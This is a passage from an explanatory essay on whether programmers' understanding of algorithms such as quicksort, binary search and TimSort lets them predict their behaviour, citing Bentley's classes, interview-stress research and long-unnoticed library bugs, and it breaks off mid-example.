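# How well engineers understand simple algorithms, whether understanding lets them predict behaviour, and what this suggests about large AI models

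## What it means to understand an algorithm and to predict its behaviour

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for solving a problem, such as putting a list of numbers in order or finding a name in a directory. Programmers write algorithms as code, which computers run. Programs and neural networks, the kind of system behind current AI models, both have a structure and a behaviour. Structure is what a system consists of and how its parts act on each other. Behaviour is what the system does when it runs, including its outputs, its failures, and the time and memory it uses. A program's structure is its code. A neural network's structure is its architecture (the layout of its calculating units) and its weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone who has a program's code has its whole structure, but people who know software well disagree about whether that person can also predict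 its behaviour.

One such disagreement took place in July 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety. In *Where Are the People Building AGI in the Non-Dumb Way?*, Johannes C. Mayer (2023) wondered why he had never met anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) as a program transparent to its operators. His example was quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. He argued that a person can "just look at the code" and get many intuitions about its properties. He thought the same would be true of far larger programs built from small components, since someone who understands a component can probably work out how it behaves inside a bigger module.

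A reader who had interviewed many software developers replied that probably fewer than 5% of them really understand quicksort, including how its performance varies on pathological lists, which are lists on which it performs far worse than usual. That figure is one person's impression, and Mayer answered that those developers had probably never tried. The two also seem to have meant different things by "understanding", and quicksort is simple enough to show the difference.

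### Quicksort on five numbers

Quicksort, an algorithm by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, sorts a list by picking one number as the "pivot" and comparing every other number with it. Smaller numbers go into one pile and the rest into another. It then treats each pile as a new list, until every pile has one number or none. The simplest rule is to use the first number as the pivot. In the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, that is 3, so 1 and 2 go into the smaller pile, and 5 and 4 go into the larger one. In the pile 1, 2, the pivot is 1, and 2 goes into a larger pile. In the pile 5, 4, the pivot is 5, and 4 goes into a smaller pile. Joining the smaller pile, the pivot and the larger pile at every stage gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. This takes six comparisons, four for the full list and one for each pile of two.

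In the programming language Python the whole method fits in a few lines:

```
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = items[0]
    smaller, larger = [], []
    for x in items[1:]:
        if x < pivot:
            smaller.append(x)
        else:
            larger.append(x)
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

A trace is a step-by-step record of a program's state as it runs on one input, here the contents of the piles after each comparison. An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches a given point. In this code, at the start of each pass through the `for` loop, every number in `smaller` is below the pivot and no number in `larger` is. This invariant holds for every possible input list, including those nobody has traced.

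### The same code on a sorted list

Suppose the program is given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. The first pivot is 1, and no number is smaller, so the other four all go into one pile. The next pivot is 2, and the remaining three again go into one pile. In total, the program makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. A sorted list of n numbers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for n = 1,000.

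Over all possible orders of the list, the average is much lower:

2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

H₁₀₀₀ is about 7.485, so a random list of 1,000 different numbers takes about 10,986 comparisons, roughly 1/45 as many as the sorted list.

The formula comes from considering one pair of numbers at a time. Let k be how many of the list's numbers lie in the range from one member of the pair to the other, counting both. If a number strictly between them becomes a pivot first, the two go into different piles and quicksort never compares them. It compares them only if one of the pair is the first pivot from that range. In a random order, each of the k numbers is equally likely to be first, so the chance is 2/k. Quicksort always compares neighbours in size (k = 2), but it compares the smallest and largest of 1,000 numbers in only one random list out of 500. There are n + 1 −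 k pairs for each k, so the average number of comparisons is the sum of (n + 1 − k) × 2/k for k from 2 to n. On a sorted list, the pivot is always the smallest number left, so it never separates a pair, and quicksort compares all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

Both figures follow from the same few lines of code, but only one is easy to derive. Once someone proposes the sorted list, school arithmetic gives 499,500. The average requires an argument about probabilities that no line of the code suggests. Thinking to try a sorted list is also difficult, because it looks like the easiest possible job for a sorting program.

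Mayer's point about components holds for whether the output is sorted. If the two inner calls return sorted piles, the outer call returns a sorted list, and a reader can check that without thinking about any particular data. The total number of comparisons is harder to predict. The loop makes one comparison for each number other than the pivot, but the total depends on how evenly the piles split at every stage, which depends on the list.

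The worst orders are very rare among random ones. Of the n! possible orders, 2ⁿ⁻¹ require the maximum number of comparisons, which is 16 out of 120 for five numbers and a negligible share for 1,000. But the lists that real programs sort are often not random. In a comment on *Everything Is Fast For Small n*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, one reader gave an anecdote about a colleague who had replaced another sorting method (heapsort, the reader thought) with quicksort, essentially because of the word "quick" in its name. The list was usually sorted already, which is one of the worst orders for simple versions of quicksort.

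A list of a thousand copies of one number also takes 499,500 comparisons, because the code puts equal numbers into `larger`. With Python's default settings, a sorted list of somewhat more than 1,000 numbers stops the program with an error, because each call makes another before it finishes and Python allows only about 1,000 nested calls. That limit isn't in the code above, so someone who understood every line would still miss the failure unless they also knew something about how Python runs the code.

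### Four things a person may have to predict

A prediction about a program can concern its output on one input, a property of all its outputs, the time and memory it will use, or the effect of a change to the code or the input. People can be good at one of these kinds of prediction and poor at another.

A person can predict an algorithm's output on one input by mental simulation, which means working out in their head what the code will do. But someone who has never heard of pivots can also say what quicksort returns for 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 if they know that it sorts. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the person understands the algorithm's structure. It is better evidence when the code is unfamiliar and has no helpful name.

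Showing that every output has a property takes a proof, because no number of traces covers every list. *How We (Don’t) Reason About Code*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, defines reasoning about code as finding and proving all the properties that hold after the code has run. It uses the notation {P} C {Q}, also from Hoare, which means that if the preconditions P hold before the code C runs, the postconditions Q hold afterwards. Even `i++`, which adds one to an integer, raises several questions, such as whether the new value is larger than the old one. It is not always larger, because an integer type has a maximum value.

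For quicksort, Q is the statement that the output contains exactly the numbers of the input, in ascending order. One can prove this using the loop invariant and a short argument from smaller lists to larger ones. But Q doesn't specify how long the program takes. Heapsort also satisfies it, as does a program that tries every order of the list until it finds a sorted one. A developer could therefore prove quicksort correct without knowing that sorted lists slow it down.

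To predict the effect of a change, a person has to compare two runs or two programs. This is easy for some edits, such as turning `<` into `>`, which makes the list come out in descending order. It is harder when a programmer fixes the sorted-list problem by taking the middle number of each pile as the pivot (the left one of the two middle numbers when the pile has an even count). The sorted list of five now takes 6 comparisons instead of 10, but 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, which needed 6 under the old rule, now takes 10. The fix changes which inputs are slowest, so it helps if sorted lists are common but not if someone deliberately chooses inputs to slow the program down.

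How hard an algorithm is to understand depends on the form it takes, even when the behaviour is the same. Mayer, in *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*, gives the example of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed point, as on a clock face. A neural network can do it using Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. He says a Python program that copied the network's method would be harder for a person to understand than the obvious Python program. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this case is untypical because the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters. He thought it would be fairer to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. In his view, the Python version would be somewhat less inscrutable, but not by a huge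 margin. Byrnes seems right that a system isn't necessarily easy to understand just because it is written in code. Quicksort is readable largely because it is short and each name in it means something.

### Five levels of understanding

In *Does GPT Really Get It?* (2025), Reid and Vempala, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose a scale for measuring how well a person or an AI model understands an algorithm. They define understanding by what it allows someone to do, rather than by internal processes. In their account, a person who knows an algorithm has a representation of it in long-term memory, and understands it to the extent that they can work with that representation to answer questions.

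Their running example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two numbers exactly. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3.

| Level | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
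| 1. Execution | Give the right output on simple inputs | Compute GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Give the steps of the run as well | Compute GCD(462, 948) and show each step |
| 3. Representation | Write the algorithm as code or as unambiguous instructions | Write a function that computes the GCD of any two integers |
| 4a. Exemplification | Find an input whose run has a given property, or report that none exists | Find the whole number x between 0 and 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps, and describe how you chose it |
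| 4b. Explanation | Explain the algorithm, or a property of its run, to a particular audience | Explain the method intuitively to a student who struggles with algebra and remainders |
| 5a. Extrapolation | Decide whether a changed algorithm always gives the same output, or find related inputs that run differently | True or false: if x > y, GCD(2x, y) needs more divisions than GCD(x, y) |
| 5b. Counterfactual reasoning | Explain in words what such changes do | Why do consecutive Fibonacci numbers make the algorithm run longest? |

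Finding GCD(462, 948) is mechanical. Dividing 948 by 462 leaves 24, dividing 462 by 24 leaves 6, and 6 divides 24, so the answer is 6. The Level 4 question about 55 is harder. Its answer is 34, which takes eight divisions. A patient person could find this by trying all 54 candidates, but it is quicker to notice that the algorithm is slowest when the smaller number goes into the larger only once at each division, because the numbers then shrink as little as possible. This happens with neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, 34, 55), where each number is the sum of the two before it. The same observation answers the Level 5 question about Fibonacci numbers. The true-or-false statement is false because GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

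Reid and Vempala define a "property" as any yes-or-no fact about the trace or about the sequence of states that the algorithm passes through. Finding a list of 1,000 numbers on which quicksort makes 499,500 comparisons is therefore a Level 4 task, and so is answering correctly that no list comes out unsorted. The two sides of the disagreement on LessWrong could both be right, because they had different standards in mind. The developer who put the share at 5% was asking for Level 4, which a programmer who can type out quicksort from memory (Level 3) may not reach. Mayer had in mind the intuitions about a program's properties that a reader gets from its code, and some of those, such as that the output is as long as the input, take almost no effort.

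Reid and Vempala intend each level to be harder than the one before, but note that the levels "do not formally follow each other". Only Level 3 includes the levels beneath it by definition. One reason a person may pass one level and not another is that they can reach the right output by some other method. Someone who lists the divisors of 24 and of 15 and picks the largest common one passes Level 1 without knowing Euclid's algorithm. Another reason is recall. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could achieve the first three levels. A developer who has memorised a textbook page is in a similar position.

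Level 4a also reverses the direction of the work. Running an algorithm leads from an input to a trace, whereas exemplification means finding an input whose trace has a given property. Skill at simulation helps little with this when the candidate inputs are all the possible orders of 1,000 numbers.

Conversely, students may answer a question about an algorithm without tracing its steps. Reid and Vempala also asked students for a network on which the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow from one point to another, adds flow along exactly six routes before it stops. Students who answered drew six parallel paths. Reid and Vempala think the students probably knew this picture and did not run the algorithm in their heads to check it. The order of difficulty of the levels also varies. The GPT models in the study, now several generations old, did better at writing code than at working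 through examples, while the students did the reverse.

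## Informal tests of working programmers

The estimate that fewer than 5% of developers really understand quicksort is based on one person's conversations and job interviews. Programmers have long quoted a similar figure, that only one in ten of them can write a correct binary search. It comes from Jon Bentley, a computer scientist who gave the problem to classes of professional programmers and described the results in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986).

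### How binary search works

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating this on what remains. To find 16 in the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38, it first checks 12. This is too small, so only 16, 23 and 38 remain. The middle one, 23, is too large, so the third check is 16, the number sought. A search for 17 makes the same three checks and then stops because no items remain. Each check eliminates at least half of the remaining items, so a list of 1,000 items needs at most 10 checks and a list of a million at most 20.

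The procedure in Lin's *Binary search algorithm* (2019), a peer-reviewed survey article, looks like this in Python, where positions in a list count from 0 and `//` divides and rounds down:

```
def binary_search(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if items[middle] < target:
            low = middle + 1
        elif items[middle] > target:
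            high = middle - 1
        else:
            return middle
    return None
```

The loop's invariant is that the target, if it is in the list, lies between positions `low` and `high`, inclusive. If a programmer writes `low < high` instead of `low <= high`, the loop can stop with one candidate still unchecked. On the list above, the program then finds 5, 12 and 23 but reports the other four numbers missing. If the programmer instead writes `low = middle` where `low = middle + 1` is needed, the program finds 2, 5, 12, 16 and 23 but never stops when it searches for 8 or 38. Someone who tested only three or four of the numbers it finds would conclude that it worked.

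### Bentley's classes

Bentley described the method to his students in words, as keeping track of the range that could hold the target and shrinking it by comparing the target with the middle item. They had a couple of hours to turn this into a program in any language, or in high-level pseudocode, an informal notation for programs. The Art of Programming's *Binary Search*, a chapter of an online tutorial, quotes his account at length. A blog post, alaska-kamtchatka's *The elusive Binary Search* (2010), quotes a version that places the courses at Bell Labs (then AT&T's research laboratory) and IBM.

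When the time was up, almost all the programmers reported that their code was correct. They then spent thirty minutes checking it with test cases. Across several classes, with more than a hundred programmers in total, ninety percent found bugs in their own programs. Bentley added that he wasn't always convinced the remaining programs were correct, so at most ten percent of the programmers got it right.

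The programmers' confidence is as informative as their bugs. Each of them knew the full structure of a short program, having just written it, but most wrongly predicted that it would work on every input. They discovered their mistake within half an hour of testing.

Bentley's account is only a paragraph long and omits the number of classes, the exact number of programmers, their experience, and the number and severity of the bugs in each program. A program that failed only on an empty list counts the same as one that never worked. Lin, drawing on the book's later edition, adds that most of the programmers who went wrong had made an error in the exit conditions (the rules for when the loop stops), and that the faulty versions mainly either failed to run or gave wrong answers in rare cases. The 90 percent figure also covers only first drafts. At work, programmers would normally run their code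 before calling it finished, and these programmers did find their own bugs once they looked.

Bentley repeated the exercise with new PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University. *Its sorta wrong*, a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes one of them, Joshua Bloch, who later reported an overflow error in Bentley's published version. Bloch remembered that most of the students' programs were broken too, but he gave no count.

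Retellings tend to drop the conditions. The tutorial that quotes Bentley at length opens by stating that more than 90% of programmers can't write binary search correctly. A Python blogger, paddy3118 (2010), writes in *Am I one of the 10% of programmers who can write* that "only 10% of programmers can write a binary search". Lin's article gives several hours instead of a couple. Bentley started this himself when he went on to write that only about ten percent of professional programmers got the program right, although his evidence was about the people in his courses.

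Bentley also cited Donald Knuth, whose *The Art of Computer Programming* is the standard reference on algorithms, for the claim that the first binary search appeared in print in 1946 and the first one without bugs only in 1962. The second date is doubtful. Lin, who draws on the same section of Knuth (6.2.1) for much of the history, dates the first version for lists of any length to 1960 and credits the mathematician Derrick Henry Lehmer. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester give the same year and name. Alexander Stepanov, who designed C++'s standard collection of algorithms, writes in his lecture notes *Searching* that Knuth credits Lehmer too. Stepanov disagrees with Knuth and prefers a version that the German computer scientist Hermann Bottenbruch published in 1962. Bentley's date may come from that version.

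Neither date is strong evidence about programmers' ability. According to Lin, the versions published before 1960 worked only for lists whose length was one less than a power of two, such as 7 or 15. Removing the middle item from such a list leaves two equal halves of the same kind (7 leaves 3 and 3), so the programmer never has to handle an uneven split. The programmers may have known about this limitation. The gap of 14 or 16 years also starts when John Mauchly, one of the designers of the early computer ENIAC, mentioned the method in a lecture, and hardly anyone had a computer to program then.

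### Repetitions on blogs

In April 2010 the blogger Mike Taylor asked his readers to write a binary search from Bentley's description, without testing it, to see whether they were among the 10% who could. In *More on binary search*, paddy3118 (2010) reports that another programmer, Darius Bacon, collected around twenty solutions from the comments and tested them. paddy3118 had spent about half an hour on his own solution, which he added to Bacon's collection along with some changes to the tests. He gives no pass rate for the twenty. alaska-kamtchatka, also without giving figures, wrote that readers on the forum reddit that month failed at rates "echoing Bentley's".

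The Art of Programming issued a similar invitation in 2011, after its author admitted to once getting binary search partly wrong in a job interview. Readers' most common errors included using a loop condition that didn't match how they had marked the end of the range, and calculating the middle position only once, before the loop, so that it never changed.

These tests don't give a failure rate for programmers in general, because readers chose whether to take part and we can't know how many tried and posted nothing. The replies do support Lin's report about Bentley's classes, that people understood the idea of halving but made mistakes at the edges of the range.

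Laughing Meme's *Binary search and testing* (2010) objected that Taylor's challenge "smells suspiciously of whiteboard-programming", the practice of making job candidates write code by hand in front of an interviewer. Programmers normally get to a working program by trying things out, and the challenge forbade that. Banning testing makes little sense if the aim is to measure whether programmers can deliver working software, but it suits the question of whether they can predict what their code will do, since a programmer who runs the code no longer has to predict anything. The post agreed with Taylor that tests increase confidence but not understanding.

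### FizzBuzz

Programmers reportedly did even worse on a much easier task. Ghory (2007), in *Using FizzBuzz to Find Developers who Grok Coding*, proposed a screening question for job interviews, based on a children's counting game. The candidate writes a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 100, but prints "Fizz" for multiples of three, "Buzz" for multiples of five, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The only difficulty is the order of the checks, because a program that checks for three first, prints "Fizz" and moves on to the next number will get 15 wrong.

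Imran Ghory thought most good programmers should be able to write FizzBuzz on paper in a couple of minutes. He claimed that the majority of computer science graduates can't, and that he had seen self-proclaimed senior programmers take more than 10 to 15 minutes. He didn't say how many people he had tested. Later versions of the story left out his caveat that he wasn't saying these people couldn't write good code, only that they would take a lot longer to do it.

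Global Nerdy (2012) traces how the story passed from Ghory to the blogger Reg Braithwaite, and from him to Jeff Atwood. Braithwaite claimed that 199 out of 200 applicants for every programming job can't write code at all. Atwood quoted this in *Why Can’t Programmers... Program?* on his blog, Coding Horror, next to a report from Dan Kegel, who had interviewed graduates unable to write a loop that counts from 1 to 10. A claim about slow candidates had become one about people who can't program at all. The 199 out of 200 is the only count in the chain, and it looks more like a figure of speech than a tally, because the quotation doesn't describe the applicants or the task they failed.

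All of these reports are about job applicants. Atwood didn't think they applied to his own readers, because he wrote in *FizzBuzz* that any programmer who cares enough to read programming blogs is already far beyond such a problem. If he was right, Taylor's volunteers were better than average and Ghory's candidates may have been worse.

### Why interviewers meet a biased sample

Good programmers tend to find a job quickly and stop looking, while weak ones keep applying. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmers are weak and apply for 20 jobs each, while the other 900 are strong and apply for 2 each. Employers then receive 2,000 applications from weak programmers and 1,800 from strong ones, so weak programmers are 10% of the population but send 53% of the applications. An interviewer could therefore truthfully report that most candidates fail, even though most programmers would pass.

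The calculation is easier to reuse with odds. The odds that an application comes from a weak programmer are the odds that a programmer is weak, multiplied by how many times more often weak programmers apply than strong ones. Here that is 1/9 × 10 = 10/9, or 10 applications from weak programmers for every 9 from strong ones.

This kind of bias could explain Ghory's majority, but it can't plausibly explain Braithwaite's figure. If 10% of programmers were weak, they would have to apply about 1,800 times as often as the others to make up 199 of every 200 applications. Either the figure is an exaggeration or many of the applicants had never worked as programmers.

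Bentley's classes don't have the same problem, because his students took part as members of a course, whether or not they were looking for work. Their employers had already selected them, and programmers at Bell Labs and IBM were, if anything, probably better than average. Programmers who sign up for a course might still differ from those who don't, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

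### What being watched does to performance

Interviews may also make competent people look incompetent. Behroozi, Shirolkar, Parnin and colleagues tested this in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (2020), and Behroozi's dissertation, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process* (2022), gives the details. They gave 48 computer science students up to 30 minutes to write, on a whiteboard, a program that finds the longest stretch of a text in which no character repeats. For "abcabcbb" the answer is "abc". Some students, chosen at random, worked alone in a closed room. The others worked with an experimenter nearby and had to explain their thinking aloud, as candidates do in real interviews.

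The researchers counted a solution as successful if it passed all three test cases, which the students could see from the start. Of the 26 students who were watched, 61.5% failed, compared with 36.3% of the 22 who worked alone. Among students who did not run out of time, those who were watched passed an average of 1.58 of the three cases, and those who worked alone passed 2.29. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the setting had no effect.

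According to the paper's abstract, being watched reduced performance "by more than half". That fits the median, which fell from three test cases to one, but the average fell by only about 31%, and the success rate fell from 64% to 38%. With so few students, the difference in success rates would not by itself be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) later put the improvement from private interviews at nearly two-fold, which is also more than the success rates show.

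"By simply being watched" is also an overstatement. The watched students had to talk while they worked, and several complained about it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of talking. NC State's press release, *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, reports that all the women in the watched group failed and all those in the private group passed. The dissertation counts five women in the watched group and four in the private group, and the release cautions that firm conclusions would need a larger sample.

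In the recordings, students who worked alone were more likely than those under observation to trace their code line by line on a test input, following it with their eyes and saying the result of each step. Many of those who failed under observation skipped this. An interviewer may therefore see less mental simulation than a candidate would do at a desk, and underestimate how well the candidate can predict what the code does.

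The participants were students with nothing at stake, and the experimenter gave no hints, so the effect could be quite different in size in real interviews. More than a third of those who worked undisturbed still failed, even though they could see the test cases. Stress seems to explain part of what interviewers report, but it explains little of Bentley's result, because his programmers had hours to work and no interviewer.

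### The quicksort estimate again

The 5% estimate came partly from job interviews, so these biases affect it too. If it came entirely from interviews, and developers who don't understand quicksort apply for ten times as many jobs as those who do, then 5% of applicants understanding quicksort would mean that about 34% of developers do. The factor of ten is invented, but it shows that the true share could be far from 5%.

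Interviews can also make the share look too high, because candidates often study algorithms specially for them. Behroozi's dissertation quotes a developer who called this "a bunch of rote memorization" and had never needed to know how the standard sorting methods work, except to please interviewers. Such a person might recite the sorted-list case in an interview and forget it within a year.

The remark also gives some support to Mayer's reply that developers who don't understand quicksort have probably never tried. Most of them can do their work with a ready-made sorting function. Mayer was fairly sure that he could work out within an hour, from the algorithm alone, which lists make quicksort slow and why, and could then change it to handle a particular bad case. He admitted that he did not yet know why those cases arise and that an hour might not be enough, and he suggested trying it as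 a test of his claim.

The two were talking about different times as well as different standards. The 5% is an estimate of held understanding, which is what a person can predict now, without further study. Mayer's hour is a guess about acquirable understanding, which is what the same person could predict after studying the code for a given time.

Which kind of understanding matters depends on the situation. If a team knows that its sorting is slow and wants to know why, acquirable understanding is enough, because someone can sit down and study the code. The programmer who switched to quicksort because of its name, for a list that was usually sorted already, needed to understand the algorithm before choosing it. Nothing looked wrong, so the programmer had no reason to spend an hour studying it.

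Bentley's test is some evidence against Mayer on acquirable understanding. The programmers had a description of the algorithm and about twice Mayer's hour, and most finished with a faulty program that they believed to be correct. But their task was harder in one respect, because a correct binary search has to work on every list, whereas showing that quicksort can be slow takes only one bad list. Mayer's hour may well be enough to find one.

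If someone ran his experiment, the participants' own opinions of how they did would be weak evidence, given how confident Bentley's students were. A better design would give people the quicksort code for an hour, without its name or any reference works, and then ask them for a list of 1,000 numbers that makes it as slow as possible and the number of comparisons it would make on that list. The experimenter could then run the code on the list and check whether it makes 499,500 comparisons. Some participants would just remember that sorted lists make quicksort slow. To identify them, the experimenter could change the code to use the middle number as the pivot and ask again.

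## Errors that experts left in standard algorithms

Experts who wrote textbooks and the libraries of ready-made routines that come with programming languages left errors in binary search and sorting that nobody noticed for years. Mayer may be right that most developers who don't understand quicksort have never tried, but these experts certainly had. They had far longer than Mayer's hour, and some had proved their programs correct.

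### The midpoint of a binary search

Joshua Bloch, who had watched Bentley dissect a broken binary search at Carnegie Mellon, later wrote the one in Java's standard library. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that his version was broken too. So was the one in *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and then tested. The error is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining range:

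```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Bentley wrote that the matching line in his program gives "the average of l and u, truncated down to the nearest integer". In ordinary arithmetic it does. But Java keeps this type of integer in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. A sum above that wraps round and comes out 2³² (4,294,967,296) too low. If `low` is 1,200,000,000 and `high` is 1,300,000,000, the computer gets

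1,200,000,000 + 1,300,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296.

Half of that is −897,483,648, and no Java list has an item at a negative position. Java stops the program with an error, while in C the results are unpredictable.

A real search fails before it gets that far. In a list of 1,300,000,001 items, a search for the last one fails at the third check, when `low` is 975,000,001 and the sum of `low` and `high` is too large. A search for the first item works because `low` stays at 0 and the sum never gets too large. The error occurs only when the list has at least roughly a billion items and the target is in the upper part of it.

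One repair is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`. In the example this gives 1,200,000,000 + 50,000,000 = 1,250,000,000, and no intermediate value exceeds `high`.

Neither proof nor testing revealed the problem. It had been in Java's library for about nine years when it broke someone's program and they reported it to Sun, the company behind Java. By then, Bentley's version had been in print for two decades.

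Bentley's proof is valid for a machine whose integers have no maximum. Python's integers have none, so the same line is correct in the Python binary search shown earlier. A reader therefore can't tell from the line alone whether it works. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering researcher, points out in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would show that the program is free of word overflow, which is exactly this error. Bentley didn't work out that his own code could overflow.

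Bloch thought lists of a billion items were inconceivable in the 1980s. But many computers of that time used 16-bit integers, whose maximum is 32,767. On those computers, the same line fails on a list of about 16,400 items. Meyer adds that some languages let a list's positions start at any number, so even a short list can cause an overflow if its position numbers are high enough.

Bloch's own correction also contained an error. In February 2008, twenty months after his post, he changed the repair he had proposed for C and C++. Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, had pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers overflows. Bloch's first repair probably worked on most machines, but the language standard didn't guarantee it.

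### Binary search in textbooks

Textbook authors did only slightly better than Bentley's classes. Pattis (1988), in *Textbook errors in binary searching*, found correct code for binary search in only five of twenty textbooks. Time pressure is a poor explanation for the errors in the other fifteen, because an author has months to get a short program right and usually has an editor and reviewers.

Twenty books is a small sample, so even if they were chosen at random, the true share of correct textbooks could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in nine to nearly half. Pattis also wrote 18 years before Bloch's report, so some of the five programs he accepted may well contain the midpoint overflow.

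### Sorting routines that would have run for weeks

The Unix operating system came with a sorting routine called `qsort`, usually a version of quicksort. *Killing Quicksort*, a 2008 blog post, points out that most real versions of quicksort make no random choices, so their speed depends on the list.

*Engineering a Sort Function* (Bentley and McIlroy, 1993) describes how the `qsort` used at Bell Labs could become extremely slow on the wrong list. Lee McMahon had written it almost two decades earlier, and it had worked reliably. Then, in the summer of 1991, Bentley and McIlroy's colleagues Allan Wilks and Rick Becker noticed that a job that should have taken a few minutes had used hours of computing time. It would have run for weeks if they hadn't stopped it.

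The cause was an "organ-pipe" list, which rises and then falls, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. McMahon's routine took its pivot from the middle of the list, which works well for sorted lists, but the middle number in an organ pipe is the largest. In the earlier Python quicksort, with the left middle number as the pivot, the first stage makes 7 comparisons and separates only the two 4s from the rest. The remaining numbers, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, form another organ pipe, and the next stage takes 5 comparisons. The total is 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16, or 4². In general, an organ pipe of 2n numbers takes n² comparisons, the figure that Wilks and Becker found for McMahon's routine.

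For a million numbers, that is 250 billion comparisons instead of about 25 million for a random list. A job that normally takes two minutes would take two weeks.

Bentley and McIlroy looked for a better `qsort` and couldn't find one. A version written at Berkeley in 1983 took quadratic time (its time grew with the square of the list's length) on random zeros and ones, because it scanned past numbers equal to the pivot and so left them all on one side. They checked about a dozen Unix libraries and could easily make the sort in every one take quadratic time. None of these inputs is unusual, and one user reminded them that many people sort precisely to bring equal items together.

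That user was complaining about the replacement Bentley and McIlroy had written. They had chosen not to tune it for special kinds of list, and it was slower than the old routine on lists with many identical items. On 100,000 random zeros and ones, the simple quicksort at its core took eight times as long as McMahon's. They changed the method and wrote a test program that generated every hard case they could find in the literature, along with reversed and half-reversed copies, and counted comparisons. The tests exposed the organ-pipe problem again. On the same tests, their final version never made more than 1.5 n log₂ n comparisons for a list of n items, which is about 15,000 for a list of 1,000.

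Most C libraries have since based their `qsort` on this work, according to *Re-engineering a qsort function (part 3)* (2022), a programmer's blog post. The post also recounts how someone tried to improve on Bentley and McIlroy's code in 1994, "with potentially disastrous results". In *qsort, once again* (2006), a discussion on the pgsql-hackers mailing list, developers of the PostgreSQL database came across what seems to be the same change. The changed routine switched to insertion sort when the pivot already had all the smaller numbers on one side and all the larger ones on the other. Insertion sort is very fast on a list that is nearly in order, but the numbers on either side of the pivot may still be out of order, and then insertion sort takes quadratic time. Tom Lane, one of the developers, noted that the shortcut wasn't in the 1993 paper and that whoever added it evidently hadn't tested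 it carefully enough.

The same blogger tested a range of current libraries in *Re-engineering a qsort function (part 2)* (2022). Five, including FreeBSD's and Android's, still took quadratic time on certain lists, mainly ones with the front half reversed. Bentley and McIlroy had published a test for that pattern 29 years earlier.

### A program that finds the bad list

Bentley and McIlroy admitted in a footnote that their routine could still take quadratic time. McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, gave a general method for making quicksort do this. A routine like `qsort` never looks at the items directly, but calls a comparison function, supplied by the user, to find out which of two items is larger. McIlroy wrote a comparison function that chooses the items' values while the sort is running.

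At the start every number is undecided, and an undecided number counts as larger than any fixed one. When quicksort compares two undecided numbers, the function fixes one of them, preferably the pivot, at a value higher than all those fixed so far. A fixed pivot is smaller than everything still undecided, so nearly the whole list goes into the pile of larger numbers. The same happens at the next stage. When the sort finishes, the fixed numbers form an ordinary list that makes that version of quicksort slow.

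This works even if quicksort picks its pivots at random, because the function fixes the values after each pivot is chosen. With random pivots, however, sorting the finished list is slow only in a run that makes the same random choices. The method requires quicksort to meet a few conditions, such as choosing each pivot with a limited number of comparisons, and every version McIlroy had seen met them.

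McIlroy could also predict how slow each version would become. One maker's `qsort` used the middle item as its pivot, and its larger pile shrank by two numbers at each stage. For an even n, the comparisons therefore add up to (n − 1) + (n − 3) + … + 1 = n²/4, exactly the number he measured. Bentley's `qsort` looks at more items before choosing a pivot, so its larger pile shrinks by about six numbers per stage, which suggests a total of about n²/12, or 0.083n². He measured 0.088n². At that rate a million numbers would take 88 billion comparisons, some 4,000 times the usual number. Someone who knows an algorithm's structure can therefore predict rare behaviour quite precisely if they look for it, but the programmers of the dozen Unix libraries had apparently not looked, or had not looked in the right places.

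### The invariant in TimSort

Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in 2002, and programmers later adapted it for Java and Android. It goes through a list from left to right, finds stretches that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. If a run is too short, TimSort sorts a few more items into it before merging. It records the lengths of the runs it hasn't merged yet. According to a comment in the Java code, these lengths satisfy an invariant: each is greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together.

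After adding a run, TimSort merges neighbouring runs until the last three lengths satisfy these conditions. The programmers believed that this was enough to make them true of the whole record. De Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, showed that it isn't. The fuller account by de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, gives this example, in which TimSort has just added the run of 30:

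120, 80, 25, 20, 30

Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, and also less than 30, TimSort merges the 25 and the 20:

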